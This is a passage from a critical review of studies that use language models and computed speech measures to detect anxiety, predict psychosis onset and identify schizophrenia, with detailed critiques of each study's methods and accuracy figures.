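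### Anxiety against a clinical diagnosis

Researchers have tested somewhat newer models against real diagnoses of anxiety, though not in therapy sessions. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) used the same Kent State University interviews as Zhu and colleagues (2025), in which nobody asks about symptoms. Of the 555 participants, 150 had an anxiety disorder (generalised anxiety, social anxiety, panic disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder) according to a structured diagnostic interview.

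Five prompted models classified each interview. Accuracy on anxiety ranged from 0.49 for GPT-4o Mini to 0.72 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while answering "no" for everyone would have scored 0.73. The models' answers did correlate with the diagnoses, but only modestly, at 0.16 to 0.38 across all the conditions tested. Four of the five models were 8 to 15 percentage points less accurate on anxiety for non-white participants than for white ones. Three of the five were small versions of OpenAI models, so larger models might do better.

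GPT-4.1 Mini had to write a short rationale before each answer, and Zhu and colleagues counted keywords in these rationales. When the model missed an anxiety disorder, it had often listed symptoms but also mentioned that the person was coping, was functioning well or had support. The researchers caution that a rationale is not direct evidence of how a model reached its answer. The interview may contribute to such mistakes because it includes questions about coping and about a good experience, so nearly everyone will mention some sign of coping.

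Models may do much better on clinical interviews. Zhu and colleagues (2025) cite a study by Ohse and colleagues in which GPT-4 rated the severity of social anxiety from semi-structured clinical interviews, and its ratings correlated at 0.79 with a self-report measure. A clinical interview presumably covers the fears themselves, so the model has less to infer.

### Anxiety in a five-minute speech

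The largest studies of anxiety use monologues rather than conversations. Teferra, Borwein and colleagues (2022), in *Screening for Generalized Anxiety Disorder From Acoustic and Linguistic Features*, recruited 2,000 people online. Each filled in the GAD-7 and then spent five minutes trying to persuade an imaginary hiring manager to give them their dream job. The task is meant to be mildly stressful, on the theory that stress brings out differences between anxious people and others.

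A model using voice features and word counts from five minutes of speech predicted who scored 10 or more on the GAD-7 with an AUROC of 0.57, barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing. Adding age, sex and income raised the AUROC to 0.62, so these three facts improved prediction nearly as much as the speech did.

In *Predicting Generalized Anxiety Disorder From Impromptu Speech Transcripts*, Teferra and Rose then fine-tuned Longformer on the same transcripts. Its AUROC was 0.64, compared with 0.58 for word counts. They attribute the improvement to context, which word counts ignore. That is plausible, but the difference could also be chance, because only about 250 people were left for the test after they discarded most of the non-anxious speakers to balance the two groups.

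They also calculated which words pushed the model towards each answer. "I" pushed it towards "anxious" in 88% of the cases where the word had a strong influence, but towards "not anxious" in phrases such as "I am imaginative". Silent pauses, which the speech recognition software transcribed as full stops, pushed it towards "not anxious" 80% of the time. Among the same speakers, however, those with more full stops in their transcripts tended to have higher GAD-7 scores (*r* = 0.12). The pattern therefore describes this network and may not hold for anxious people in general.

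Every individual word category correlated only weakly with the GAD-7, including words about anxiety (0.06) and "I" (0.05). The task probably explains some of this, since anxious people pitching for a job have good reason not to mention their anxiety. But asking about anxiety directly does not guarantee good results. In *Toward Linguistic Recognition of Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, Rook, Mazza and colleagues (2022) had over 140 students write about an anxious experience at university. Models using word counts reached a precision and sensitivity of only about 0.6.

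Smaller studies have linked social anxiety to different kinds of words. Teferra and Rose describe one in which 42 patients writing about a painful memory used more "I" and more anxiety words than healthy people. In another, 24 patients giving a speech differed from healthy people only in using more positive-emotion words.

### Anxiety scores inferred from a depression questionnaire

The abstract of *Evaluating Large Language Models for Anxiety, Depression, and Stress Detection* (Arcan and Niland, 2025) reports a much higher figure, an F1 of 0.883 for a compact version of RoBERTa on an anxiety item about worry, using DAIC-WOZ interviews. The paper's results table, however, gives the same model an F1 of 0.68 on that item and an AUROC of 0.52, which is close to chance. The model did better on the other anxiety item, with an AUROC of 0.70. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, which rated the anxiety in a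 passage from zero to three, had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.53 on both items.

Even the better result doesn't clearly show that a model detected anxiety. Arcan and Niland had only the participants' PHQ-8 scores, which measure depression, and inferred the anxiety scores from them with a method from a Swedish population study. A model that predicted these labels perfectly would have learned to predict scores on a depression questionnaire. They also cut the interviews into passages of at most 50 words and gave every passage its speaker's score, so a remark about liking the beach could be labeled as an example of severe anxiety.

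The stress model had an F1 of 0.904, but it was trained and tested on social media posts. Posts from forums such as r/Stressed were labelled stressed, and posts from forums such as r/Happy were labelled not stressed. A model can separate the two groups by subject matter alone, without detecting whether the writers were stressed.

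## Predicting psychosis from one interview: the 2015 Columbia study and its successors

Bedi, Carrillo and colleagues (2015) interviewed 34 young people at clinical high risk of psychosis, five of whom later became psychotic. In *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths*, they reported that three measures of speech, taken from the interview transcripts, separated those five from the other 29 with 100% accuracy. The procedure the paper describes cannot produce this figure, though later papers often cite it.

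Most people at clinical high risk never develop psychosis, and clinicians cannot yet reliably tell who will, so a reliable forecast would be valuable. In the earliest studies 40–50% developed psychosis, but recent large studies put the figure closer to 15–20%, according to *The electroencephalography protocol for the Accelerating Medicines Partnership® Schizophrenia Program*.

### The interviews

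The participants were 14 to 27 years old and came to a New York research clinic through schools, clinicians or its website. All had mild psychotic symptoms that had begun or worsened in the previous year. Between 2007 and early 2012, trained interviewers talked with each participant for about an hour and encouraged them to describe the changes they had experienced, what had helped, and what they expected of the future.

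The researchers then rated everyone's symptoms every three months for up to two and a half years, using the Structured Interview for Prodromal Syndromes (SIPS). Five people developed schizophrenia or the related schizoaffective disorder, at 3, 4, 8, 12 and 16 months after the interview. Researchers call such people converters. The other 29 did not become psychotic during follow-up, which lasted only 18 months for three of them. Bedi and colleagues excluded another participant because her outcome was unclear.

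### From an hour of talk to three numbers

The program removes the punctuation from a transcript, divides it into phrases and reduces each word to its dictionary form. It then gives each word a vector from latent semantic analysis, a method from the 1990s that counts which words occur together in a large body of text, in this case educational materials. Each vector has 300 to 400 numbers. The vector for phrase *i* is the average of the vectors of its *N* words:

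*L*ᵢ = (*l*ᵢ₁ + *l*ᵢ₂ + … + *l*ᵢ_N) / *N*

First-order coherence is the average cosine similarity of neighbouring phrases, with the angle brackets standing for the average over the whole interview:

FOC = ⟨cos(*L*ᵢ, *L*ᵢ₊₁)⟩

Second-order coherence is the mean similarity between each phrase and the phrase two places later, ⟨cos(*L*ᵢ, *L*ᵢ₊₂)⟩. Bedi and colleagues also calculated the minimum, median and standard deviation of both sets of similarities. They ended up using the minimum for neighbouring phrases, which marks the sharpest break in meaning in the interview.

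Using the minimum makes a person's score depend on a single pair of phrases from an hour of talk. As an interview gets longer, the minimum can only fall or stay the same, so talkative people will tend to look less coherent. The paper describes no correction for this.

To check that the measure responds to disorder at all, the researchers took chapters from six classic books, including *Moby Dick* and *Pride and Prejudice*, and moved between 10% and 100% of the sentences to random places. Minimum and average coherence both fell as they moved more sentences. This is reassuring, although a shuffled chapter is far more disordered than the speech of a teenager with mild symptoms.

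The other two numbers describe grammar. One is how often the person used "that", "what", "whatever", "which" and "whichever" as determiners, adjusted for phrase length. These words often introduce a subordinate clause, so a low frequency suggests simple sentences. The other is the number of words in the longest phrase.

### The convex hull

The three numbers place each person at a point in three-dimensional space. Bedi and colleagues classified the points using a convex hull, the smallest solid without dents that contains a given set of points. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. They drew the hull around the people who did not develop psychosis and predicted psychosis for anyone outside it.

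All five converters lay outside the hull of the 29 non-converters. Columbia University Medical Center's press release, *Who Will Develop Psychosis?*, attributes the study's 100% accuracy to this. But the researchers had drawn the hull around the non-converters, so all 29 would have been inside it whatever their speech was like.

The paper itself describes a stricter test that leaves out one person at a time, as Ishikawa and Duke did on E-DAIC. Bedi and colleagues drew the hull around the remaining non-converters, checked whether the person left out fell inside or outside it, and reported 100% accuracy.

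This is geometrically impossible. Some of the non-converters must sit at the corners of the hull, like the pins that hold a stretched rubber band in place. When one of them is left out, that person falls outside the hull of the other 28, so the method wrongly predicts psychosis, unless another non-converter has exactly the same three numbers. A solid in three dimensions has at least four corners, so the method can correctly classify at most 25 of the 29 non-converters, and at most 30 of all 34 people, or 88%.

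The true figure is probably much lower, because four corners is the minimum. Roughly normal distributions for the three features would put about 14 of the 29 people at corners on average. The method would then give a false alarm for about half of the non-converters, and its accuracy would be about 59%.

Sellier Silva, Ahrens and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion without the geometry. In their review, *Speech and Language Markers as Longitudinal Predictors of Youth Mental Health*, they write that Bedi and colleagues evaluated the classifier on its training data, without cross-validation. This contradicts Bedi and colleagues' description of their method but fits their result. Yet the reviewers give the study 8 out of 8 on a risk-of-bias checklist, the best score of the 11 studies they cover. The checklist covers recruitment and follow-up, and has no item on how researchers tested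 a model.

The result for the converters is sounder. The hull is built without them, so removing one does not change it, and all five fall outside it under either procedure. The study still lacks a valid estimate of how many non-converters the method would wrongly flag.

### How the features were chosen

Even the result for the five converters depends on the choice of features, and Bedi and colleagues had many to choose from. The software they used sorts words into 36 grammatical categories, and they had at least eight summaries of coherence, which makes at least 288 possible pairs of one summary and one category. With only five converters, some pairs would probably separate the groups by chance.

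Bedi and colleagues write that they used the coherence measure that "best contributed" to the classification. They included the length of the longest phrase because people developing psychosis often say little, but they give no reason for choosing determiners over other parts of speech. Their wording suggests that they made these choices after looking at all 34 outcomes. If so, each person left out of the hull had already influenced the choice of features, which is a form of leakage that leaving people out one at a time does not remove.

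The researchers tested whether the separation could be due to chance. In one test, they repeatedly picked five non-converters at random and checked whether all five fell outside the hull of the other 24, which happened less than 5% of the time. But they kept the same three features throughout, and a fair test would have repeated the search for the best features each time.

The link between the features and the participants' symptoms is also weaker than the emphasis on coherence suggests. A broad comparison with all the symptom ratings found nothing significant. A weighted combination of the three features then correlated at 0.57 with a combination of symptom ratings (*p* = 0.046). Coherence contributed almost nothing to this result, with a weight of −0.02, compared with −0.68 for the longest phrase and −0.54 for determiners. The correlation mostly reflected "negative" symptoms, such as reduced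 speech and emotional expression.

### Clinical ratings and the simplest forecast

Bedi and colleagues emphasise that speech analysis outperformed clinical ratings. They entered the baseline SIPS ratings into several classifiers, and the best correctly classified 27 of the 34 people (79%). It missed three of the five converters and wrongly flagged four of the 29 non-converters.

This is easy to beat, because predicting "no psychosis" for everyone would have been right for 29 participants (85%). The ratings' AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. One likely reason is that the researchers had selected participants with the same instrument, so everyone already had symptoms in a similar range.

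The researchers were more cautious in Psychiatric News' *More Than Words* (2015) than in their paper's title. "Now discrimination is not the same as prediction," Bedi said. Cheryl Corcoran, the senior author, said that "our 100 percent record will not persist", but that 90 or even 80 percent accuracy would still beat clinical ratings. In this group, however, predicting that nobody would become psychotic would have been more than 80 percent accurate.

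In *Detecting clinically significant events through automated language analysis*, Foltz, Rosenstein and Elvevåg (2016) found the Columbia study exciting but "a bit discouraging", because the field was still only "promising" after years of similar work. They blamed small datasets that researchers had collected for other purposes, and called for testing models on people whose data had not been used to build them.

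### A second group, in Los Angeles

Corcoran, Carrillo and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of psychosis across protocols and risk cohorts using automated language analysis*, applied the approach to 59 people at clinical high risk at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Nineteen of them developed psychosis within two years. The participants had listened to a story, retold it, answered questions such as "is it true?", and made up a story of their own, rather than giving a long interview.

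Their answers were too short for comparing phrases, averaging fewer than 20 words, compared with over 120 in New York. Corcoran and colleagues instead compared words five to eight words apart. They kept the 11 measures that differed significantly between converters and non-converters and added three from the New York study. They condensed these into four factors and trained a logistic regression on them.

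Cross-validated accuracy was 83%, or about 49 of the 59 people. Predicting "no psychosis" for everyone would have been right for 40 people (68%), so this is a clearer improvement over that baseline than any result in the New York data. The 83% is probably too high, though, because the researchers chose the 11 measures using all 59 people, including those they later left out for testing.

They then tested the model on a second cohort, the original 34 New Yorkers. It correctly identified three of the five converters and 24 of the 29 non-converters. Its total of 27 correct predictions (79%) matched that of the clinical ratings in 2015 and was two fewer than predicting no psychosis for anyone would have achieved. Of the eight people it flagged, three became psychotic. Still, the AUROC of 0.72 suggests that the model ranked people better than chance.

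This falls short of an external validation because three of the model's 14 measures came from the New York study, and Corcoran and colleagues rescaled and rotated the New York data to match the UCLA data before applying the model. That procedure does not use participants' outcomes, but it requires interviews from a whole group, so a clinic could not apply it to its first patient.

The specific signs from 2015 replicated poorly. Phrase length did not predict psychosis at UCLA, perhaps because the answers were so short. The new model used the maximum, minimum and variance of coherence, along with possessive pronouns such as "my" and "their", which converters used less. When Corcoran and colleagues drew new convex hulls using three of their factors, 8 of the 19 UCLA converters and 2 of the 5 New York converters fell inside. All five New York converters had been outside in 2015.

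The New York converters may have used short phrases, but they talked for longer at a time than the non-converters. Their uninterrupted answers averaged 182 words, against 130, so the idea that converters say little also needs qualifying.

### Semantic density and talk of voices

Of the three teams, only Rezaii, Walker and Wolff (2019) used a held-out set, in *A machine learning approach to predicting psychosis using semantic density*. They trained their model on 30 people at clinical high risk, seven of whom became psychotic, and tested it on 10 others, five of whom did. All 40 had taken part in a larger study at Emory University. The transcripts came from the SIPS itself, so the participants were answering direct questions about symptoms.

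The model uses only two measures. Semantic density is meant to capture how much a sentence conveys relative to its length. The program adds up the vectors of a sentence's content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) to get a vector for the sentence. It then looks for a weighted set of word vectors that comes close to the same total. If *m* components are enough to reproduce a sentence with *n* content words, its density is

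*D* = *m* / *n*

A sentence with four content words that reduces to two components has a density of 0.5. Sentences reduce to fewer components when their words overlap in meaning or add little to the main idea. People's ratings of 72 sentences had a correlation of 0.42 with the program's.

To find the other measure, Rezaii and colleagues looked for words whose meanings were closer to the converters' sentences than to the writing of 30,000 Reddit users, even if the converters never used those words. The top 50 formed 14 clusters, one of which consisted of "voice", "hear", "sound", "loud" and "chant". Each participant's score was the similarity between this cluster and their closest sentence.

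In the training group, the two measures together identified six of the seven converters and wrongly flagged one of the 23 non-converters. In the held-out group, the model identified four of the five converters and flagged none of the others, for an accuracy of 90%.

| Study and method | People tested | Converters | Converters found | Accuracy | Accuracy of predicting "no psychosis" for everyone |
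|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi, hull around all non-converters | 34 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 85% |
| Bedi, clinical ratings | 34 | 5 | 2 | 79% | 85% |
| Corcoran, UCLA cross-validation | 59 | 19 | – | 83% | 68% |
| Corcoran, UCLA model in New York | 34 | 5 | 3 | 79% | 85% |
| Rezaii, training group | 30 | 7 | 6 | 93% | 77% |
| Rezaii, held-out group | 10 | 5 | 4 | 90% | 50% |

Rezaii and colleagues' held-out result is the most credible in the table, but it is based on ten people, all men. Half became psychotic, compared with about one in five at a typical clinic, so false alarms matter much more in practice than in this test. If the model's true specificity were only 0.80, it would still classify all five non-converters correctly about a third of the time. In a group where 20% convert, half of the people flagged at that specificity and a sensitivity of 0.80 would never become psychotic.

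Talk of voices raises the same concern as Ellie's follow-up questions in DAIC-WOZ, because an interviewer who hears about a strange noise will ask more about it. Rezaii and colleagues checked for this and found that the interviewers' own words about voices and sounds did not significantly predict psychosis (*p* = 0.134), and that converters and non-converters had nearly identical average ratings for hallucinations and similar experiences (1.20 and 1.19). The first result is weak evidence against this concern because there were only seven converters. The ratings are stronger evidence, since they suggest that the converters' talk about sounds contained something the clinicians' scores did not reflect.

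Even so, the model partly detects reported symptoms. One participant who later developed psychosis described a noise like a distant motor that never went away entirely. A clinician would recognise that as relevant, but not a slight drop in the average similarity of phrases.

### Reviews and a failed prediction

Zhang, Carrió and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing*, reviewed 15 studies with 1,313 participants. Only the three studies described above specifically tested how well language predicts psychosis. The review reports accuracies of 79% to 100% for these three and advises caution because the samples were small and the methods differed. The lowest and highest figures both come from the same 34 people in New York, and only 36 participants across the three studies developed psychosis.

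Sellier Silva and colleagues, whose review also covers depression and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, found no two independent studies that used the same procedure and the same measures. They conclude that this literature has no replicable findings so far.

Findings conflict on whether coherence is lower or higher in people at risk of psychosis. In Zhang and colleagues' review, three studies found lower coherence in people at risk than in healthy people, one found that most people at risk had a typical profile, and one found higher coherence. Some of the disagreement may arise because the studies calculated coherence in different ways. These comparisons are also of little use for forecasting, because a trait that everyone at high risk shares cannot identify the few who will become psychotic.

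A more recent attempt at prediction failed. Tan, Lieu and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Ultra-High Risk Outcomes Using Linguistic and Acoustic Measures*, used recordings from 41 people in Singapore at high risk of psychosis. Each had 10 seconds to prepare and 45 seconds to speak as if competing to be named the most interesting person in Singapore. Twelve later became psychotic, 14 still had symptoms that put them at high risk, and 15 recovered enough to leave the high-risk category.

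Tan and colleagues measured how much people said, how fluently they spoke, how similar in meaning neighbouring words were, and how their voices sounded. They tested each person with a model trained and tuned without that person's data. The best model for predicting psychosis had a balanced accuracy of 0.595, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.282 to 0.764, so it was not reliably better than guessing. Coherence did not differ significantly between the groups. Prediction failed even though the converters' recordings all came from the 12 months before they became psychotic, when any signs should have been relatively strong.

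The short task may explain this result. A 45-second speech gives a program little to measure, and Tan and colleagues suggest that it may be too short to assess coherence. They also used newer word vectors instead of latent semantic analysis.

The models were better at predicting recovery. Balanced accuracy was 0.741 (0.521 to 0.882) with language alone and 0.851 (0.508 to 0.944) when the sound of the voice was added. Converters said less and hesitated more than people who recovered, but did not differ significantly from those whose symptoms persisted. Earlier studies had counted both of these groups as non-converters. A model could therefore seem to predict psychosis when it was mainly identifying people who would recover, and its accuracy would depend on how many of them were in the sample.

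Researchers can now test these ideas on far more people. Zhang and colleagues report that the Accelerating Medicines Partnership Schizophrenia Program has released a large multilingual collection of transcripts from people at clinical high risk, along with their later outcomes. The most informative test would be to run the New York, UCLA and Emory models on this collection without changing their features or cutoffs.

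## Schizophrenia and the measurement of coherent speech across languages

The Columbia, UCLA and Emory studies looked for faint signs of disorder in people who were not yet psychotic. Semantic coherence should be easier to test in people who already have schizophrenia, since some of them speak in ways that any listener would struggle to follow. Many studies find that computed coherence differs between patients and healthy people, but some find it lower in patients and others find it higher.

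### Disorganised speech as clinicians rate it

Psychiatrists judge disorganised thinking mainly from speech, and call it formal thought disorder. *Reading Between the Lines* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two of its forms: derailment, in which an idea is related only obliquely, or not at all, to the one before it, and tangentiality, in which the answer strays from the question. Clinicians rate such features on scales like the Thought and Language Disorder scale, where a derailment score of 0 means none, 3 means severe, and 4 means incoherent speech.

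*Modeling Incoherent Discourse in Non-Affective Psychosis* quotes a patient talking about joy: "I am under tension, I cannot feel joy that you, namely, look stupid." The patient adds that "therefore" they have already conned the listener. The passage has many connecting words, such as "when", "then" and "therefore", but the ideas they join do not belong together. Linguists call the surface links cohesion and the connection in meaning coherence. This patient's speech has much more cohesion than coherence.

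### Similarity as a stand-in for coherence

In 2007 Elvevåg and colleagues proposed measuring this loss of connection by computer, using latent semantic analysis, which also supplied the word vectors in the Columbia study. *The contribution of prosody to machine classification of schizophrenia* reports that they compared each interview answer with the interviewer's question, so an answer that strayed from the question would have a low similarity. The review *Linguistic findings in persons with schizophrenia* reports that the method separated patients from healthy people with 80% accuracy. Later researchers mostly compared neighbouring words or phrases instead.

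Studies using semantic similarity to measure incoherence have had inconsistent results. In *Validation of natural language processing methods capturing semantic incoherence in the speech*, Just, Bröcker and colleagues (2023) note that later studies failed to replicate the link between question-and-answer similarity and clinicians' ratings. They also cite a study by Iter and colleagues in which only four of 20 versions of the similarity measures distinguished patients from controls.

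He, Grodzki and colleagues (2026), in *Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts*, give an example in which measuring coherence by word similarity rates a scrambled sentence as more coherent than the original. With a standard set of English word vectors, neighbouring words have an average similarity of 0.160 in "A fox jumped over the tree" and 0.194 in the scrambled "fox tree jumped over the a". The scrambled version probably scores higher because it puts two nouns side by side and two articles side by side. It also scores higher with newer models that take context into account, at 0.512 versus 0.465 with BERT and 0.982 versus 0.981 with GPT-2.

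Bedi and colleagues found that coherence fell when they shuffled whole sentences in chapters of classic novels, which creates jumps between topics. The fox example instead shuffles the words within a single sentence, and one sentence proves little. A similarity measure can detect a change of subject, but it is much less able to detect incoherence when a speaker stays on one subject and makes no sense, like the patient who kept returning to tension and joy.

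### Fourteen measures in Danish, German and Chinese

*Speech disturbances in schizophrenia* (Parola, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether published findings hold across languages. The researchers collected transcripts from 187 people with schizophrenia (111 Danish, 25 German and 51 Chinese speakers) and 200 matched controls, who all described short animations of moving triangles. They then calculated 14 coherence measures that earlier papers had used.

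Only second-order coherence, which compares units two places apart, generalised across the samples and languages. German and Chinese patients showed some of the reductions in coherence found in earlier studies, but Danish patients had higher coherence than Danish controls. The measures' associations with symptoms were also generally inconsistent across languages and rating scales.

The small German sample (25 patients and 29 controls) might explain the missing effect in that language. Sample size is a poor explanation for the Danish result, which comes from the largest group and runs in the opposite direction. A clinic that used a low score as a warning sign could therefore find that the opposite holds in another language. Parola and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including differences between the languages, between the patients, and between the aspects of speech that each measure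 reflects.

### 131 measures against human judgement

He and colleagues tested whether the measures track coherence at all. They used texts by the general public that people had already rated for coherence from 1 to 3: 4,800 in English, 1,002 in Danish and 500 in Chinese. They calculated 131 measures for each text. A measure passed if its correlation with the ratings had the same sign in all three languages, was significant in at least two, and was at least nearly significant in the third.

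Six measures passed. In less coherent texts, neighbouring sentences were less similar on average, the distribution of these similarities was more skewed, and sentences differed more from the running average of everything before them. Related words formed fewer clusters, and both the next sentence and the next word were harder to predict. The predictability of the next word in English had the strongest correlation, with an absolute value of 0.358, which accounts for only about 13% of the variation in how the texts ranked. All the other correlations were weaker than 0.3.

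The most common kind of measure in schizophrenia research, average similarity between neighbouring words, did not pass. With ordinary word vectors, it had no significant correlation with coherence in any of the languages. With BERT, greater similarity was associated with higher coherence in English but lower coherence in Chinese. Second-order similarity, the one measure that held up in Parola and colleagues' study, did not pass either. It may therefore distinguish patients from controls for some reason other than coherence, although the two teams may have calculated it differently.

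Human ratings are unreliable, which limits how strongly any measure can correlate with them. When three experts rated patients' speech for He and colleagues, their average agreement beyond chance (weighted kappa) was only 0.31. Their combined rating had a reliability of 0.573, so even a perfect measure of coherence would be expected to correlate with it at about 0.76, the square root of 0.573. Agreement on the English texts was similarly low. This unreliability weakens the observed correlations, but it cannot reduce a strong correlation to 0.2 or 0.3.

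The experts rated the coherence of 94 English speakers who had described three pictures for a minute each, without knowing anyone's diagnosis. People in a first episode of psychosis were clearly less coherent than healthy controls, people with chronic schizophrenia were somewhat less coherent, and those at clinical high risk did not differ significantly from controls. Less coherent speakers also had more severe delusions (*r* = −0.42). When He and colleagues tested eight computed measures on the same speech, three were significantly related to the ratings. They did not correct for running eight tests, and only the lopsidedness of sentence similarities (*p* = 0.004) would clearly survive a correction.

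### Why some patients' speech looks more similar

The contradiction arises partly because some studies compare neighbouring words and others compare neighbouring sentences. A person can draw their words from a narrow range, which makes neighbouring words similar, and still jump from one idea to the next, which makes neighbouring sentences dissimilar. He et al. cite several studies that found increased similarity in patients, which researchers now often describe as a "shrunk" semantic space. The older theory predicted a wider space, because looser associations should produce larger jumps in meaning.

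Coherence scores also depend on the word vectors used. Just and colleagues studied 71 German-speaking patients in Berlin, who explained what sadness, fear, anger and happiness meant to them and recalled a time they had felt each. The researchers used two formulas for coherence, one comparing neighbouring sentences and the other comparing each sentence with the average of the whole answer. With the same vectors, the two formulas gave strongly correlated scores (*r* = 0.97 and 0.92). With the same formula but different vectors, the correlation was only 0.53 to 0.58. Lower coherence was significantly associated with more disorganised symptoms when measured with one set of vectors (*r* = −0.31 and −0.36), but the association was weaker and not significant with the other.

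People with schizophrenia also differ in their symptoms. Some derail, while others say little or repeat themselves. In the Berlin data, patients with more negative symptoms, such as reduced speech, had lower coherence on all four scores. A sample with more people who say little or repeat themselves could still have a higher average similarity, but these results do not support a simple version of that explanation.

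Researchers may get more consistent results from how similarity changes over time than from its average. In *Altered temporal scaling of semantic similarity fluctuations in psychosis*, Moreno Ancalmo, Topal and colleagues (2026) analysed speakers of Swiss German, German and Turkish. They calculated the similarity of each word to the next and treated the results as a series. They cut a running total of the series into windows of *n* words, removed the straight-line trend from each window, and measured the size of the remaining fluctuations, *F*(*n*). The exponent α describes how quickly the fluctuations grow with the window:

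*F*(*n*) ∝ *n*^α

A random series has an α of 0.5, and a higher value means that stretches of high or low similarity tend to persist. In all three datasets, α was about 0.03 higher in people with schizophrenia than in the comparison group, after adjusting for age, sex and amount of speech. Among the Turkish speakers, the difference was significant for chronic schizophrenia but not for first-episode psychosis or schizoaffective disorder.

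The method needs at least 101 words without interruption, which excluded half of the 40 Swiss patients. It would therefore be of little use for people whose illness makes them say very little. Moreno Ancalmo and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each dataset. Finding a group difference in the same direction in three datasets is good evidence that the difference is real, but it does not show that a cutoff from Zürich would work in Izmir.

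### A Japanese study of conversation

The best recent result for computed language measures comes from *An integrative NLP framework identifies multilevel linguistic phenotypes of schizophrenia across tasks* (Nakamura, Kano and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded 104 patients with schizophrenia and 101 healthy people at ten Japanese hospitals and clinics. Participants came two to five times, at least a month apart. At each visit they chatted about everyday topics, told a folktale or *Cinderella*, and described a picture.

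The researchers calculated 76 features from the participants' words alone. They used factor analysis to sort the features into nine groups, chose one feature from each, and fitted a model on 80% of the participants. They kept all of a person's visits on the same side of the split, which rules out subject leakage. On the remaining 20%, the model for free conversation had an AUROC of 0.87, a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.90. These figures are consistent with it correctly classifying 16 of 21 patients and 18 of 20 controls. With so few people, the confidence interval for the AUROC is wide, from 0.74 to 0.97.

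The model's results support using language to detect schizophrenia more than they support the original idea about coherence. Three of its nine features were significantly associated with schizophrenia, and two of those were grammatical. Patients used fewer adverbs and fewer case particles, the short words that mark who did what to whom in a Japanese sentence. The third feature was the average similarity between pairs of words, which was higher in patients, so a program that treated low similarity as a sign of schizophrenia would have been wrong here. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity multiplied the odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis by 2.3.

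English has no direct equivalent of case particles, so the model would need changes before it could be used on English transcripts. Nakamura and colleagues note that studies of Turkish, which also builds words from clearly separable parts, have found the same pattern of fewer grammatical markers and higher word similarity. They suggest that a loss of grammatical marking may be easier to detect in such languages.

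### Conversation and picture description

In the Japanese study, patients used fewer adverbs in all three tasks, but the difference was largest in conversation. Case particles and word similarity were informative in conversation and picture description. Simpler sentence structure appeared in storytelling, possibly because free conversation lets a speaker avoid difficult constructions. Classification worked about equally well in each task but relied on different features.

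The task matters more for measures based on neighbouring sentences. Chen and colleagues compared phone diaries by people who hear voices with picture descriptions by people in a first episode of psychosis. They trained models to estimate the severity of disorganised speech from the similarity of neighbouring sentences, and tested each model on people left out of its training data. The estimates correlated with human ratings at 0.513 for the diaries and 0.159 for the picture descriptions. A picture keeps everyone on one subject, so the software has fewer changes of subject to detect. The groups also differed in illness and were rated on different scales, which may account for part of the gap.

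Just and colleagues cite evidence that structured questions work better than free conversation for measuring coherence, and they also make participants easier to compare. In conversation, an interviewer's questions influence the subject and length of an answer, and removing the interviewer's words from the transcript does not remove that influence.

### Surprisal

Language models offer a measure that does not depend on similarity. Surprisal is how unexpected a word is, given the words before it:

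surprisal(*w*ᵢ) = −log *P*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁)

A word's surprisal is low if a language model gives it a probability of one half, and high if the model gives it one in ten thousand. A text's perplexity is the exponential of its average surprisal. Perplexity reflects grammar, meaning and context together. Of the measures of next-word predictability, it had the strongest correlation with coherence in He and colleagues' English texts.

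*A Computational Approach to Analyzing Disrupted Language in Schizophrenia* (Premananth and Espy-Wilson, 2025) measured surprisal and coherence in 140 unstructured interviews with 39 people in Maryland, some with schizophrenia and some healthy. The average surprisal per sentence, calculated with GPT-2, was 50.98 for patients and 50.45 for controls. Coherence between neighbouring sentences was 0.27 for patients and 0.28 for controls.

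Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are tiny, and the paper reports no significance test for either. Each sentence's surprisal was summed over its words, so sentences that were about 1% longer would produce the same result. Premananth and Espy-Wilson attribute the small differences to patients' mild or moderate symptoms. They did find that average surprisal rose with overall symptom severity, while coherence hardly changed.

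A more specific measure tracks how surprisal changes as the model receives more of the earlier conversation. Words normally become easier to predict with more context. He and colleagues describe a study by Sharpe and colleagues in which this improvement was smaller for patients with disorganised speech, as if their words depended less on what had come long before. This measure is closer to what a clinician means by losing the thread than an average over neighbouring words is.

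### Pauses

A plain transcript leaves out silences, but speech recognition software can record when each phrase starts and ends. Chen and colleagues used these times to add pauses to coherence measures. Their data were diaries, picture descriptions and accounts of dreams, all rated for disorganised speech. The table gives the correlation between the models' estimates and the human ratings.

| Speech | People | Coherence only | Pauses only | Both |
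|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone diaries | 140 | 0.544 | 0.498 | 0.545 |
| Picture descriptions | 72 | 0.345 | 0.402 | 0.403 |
| Dream accounts | 43 | 0.349 | 0.316 | 0.417 |
| Average | – | 0.413 | 0.405 | 0.455 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that pauses and coherence complement each other. Combining them did raise the average, but only the dream accounts, which came from the smallest group, clearly benefited. Pauses added almost nothing to coherence in the diaries, and coherence added almost nothing to pauses in the picture descriptions. The researchers also chose the best of 24 coherence measures and the better of two sets of pause features for each kind of speech after seeing the results, so all these figures are probably somewhat too high.

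The most informative pause feature was the number of pauses, which correlated with the ratings at 0.507 in the diaries and 0.524 in the picture descriptions. Longer diaries were also rated as more disorganised (*r* = 0.437). A person who talks for longer has more opportunities both to pause and to derail, so the count may partly measure the amount of speech. Still, pauses predicted the ratings for these two collections even though the raters had only written transcripts and could not hear the pauses.

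Automatic transcription can also distort coherence scores. The software got 14.5% of the words in the diaries wrong and made more errors when speech was more disorganised (*r* = 0.24). Wrong words can lower the similarity between sentences, so some of the apparent incoherence may come from transcription errors.

These models estimate severity among people with psychotic symptoms, and the three groups included no healthy people. The models might help a clinic follow a patient's speech over time, but they have not been tested for detecting schizophrenia.

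### Medication, education and stage of illness

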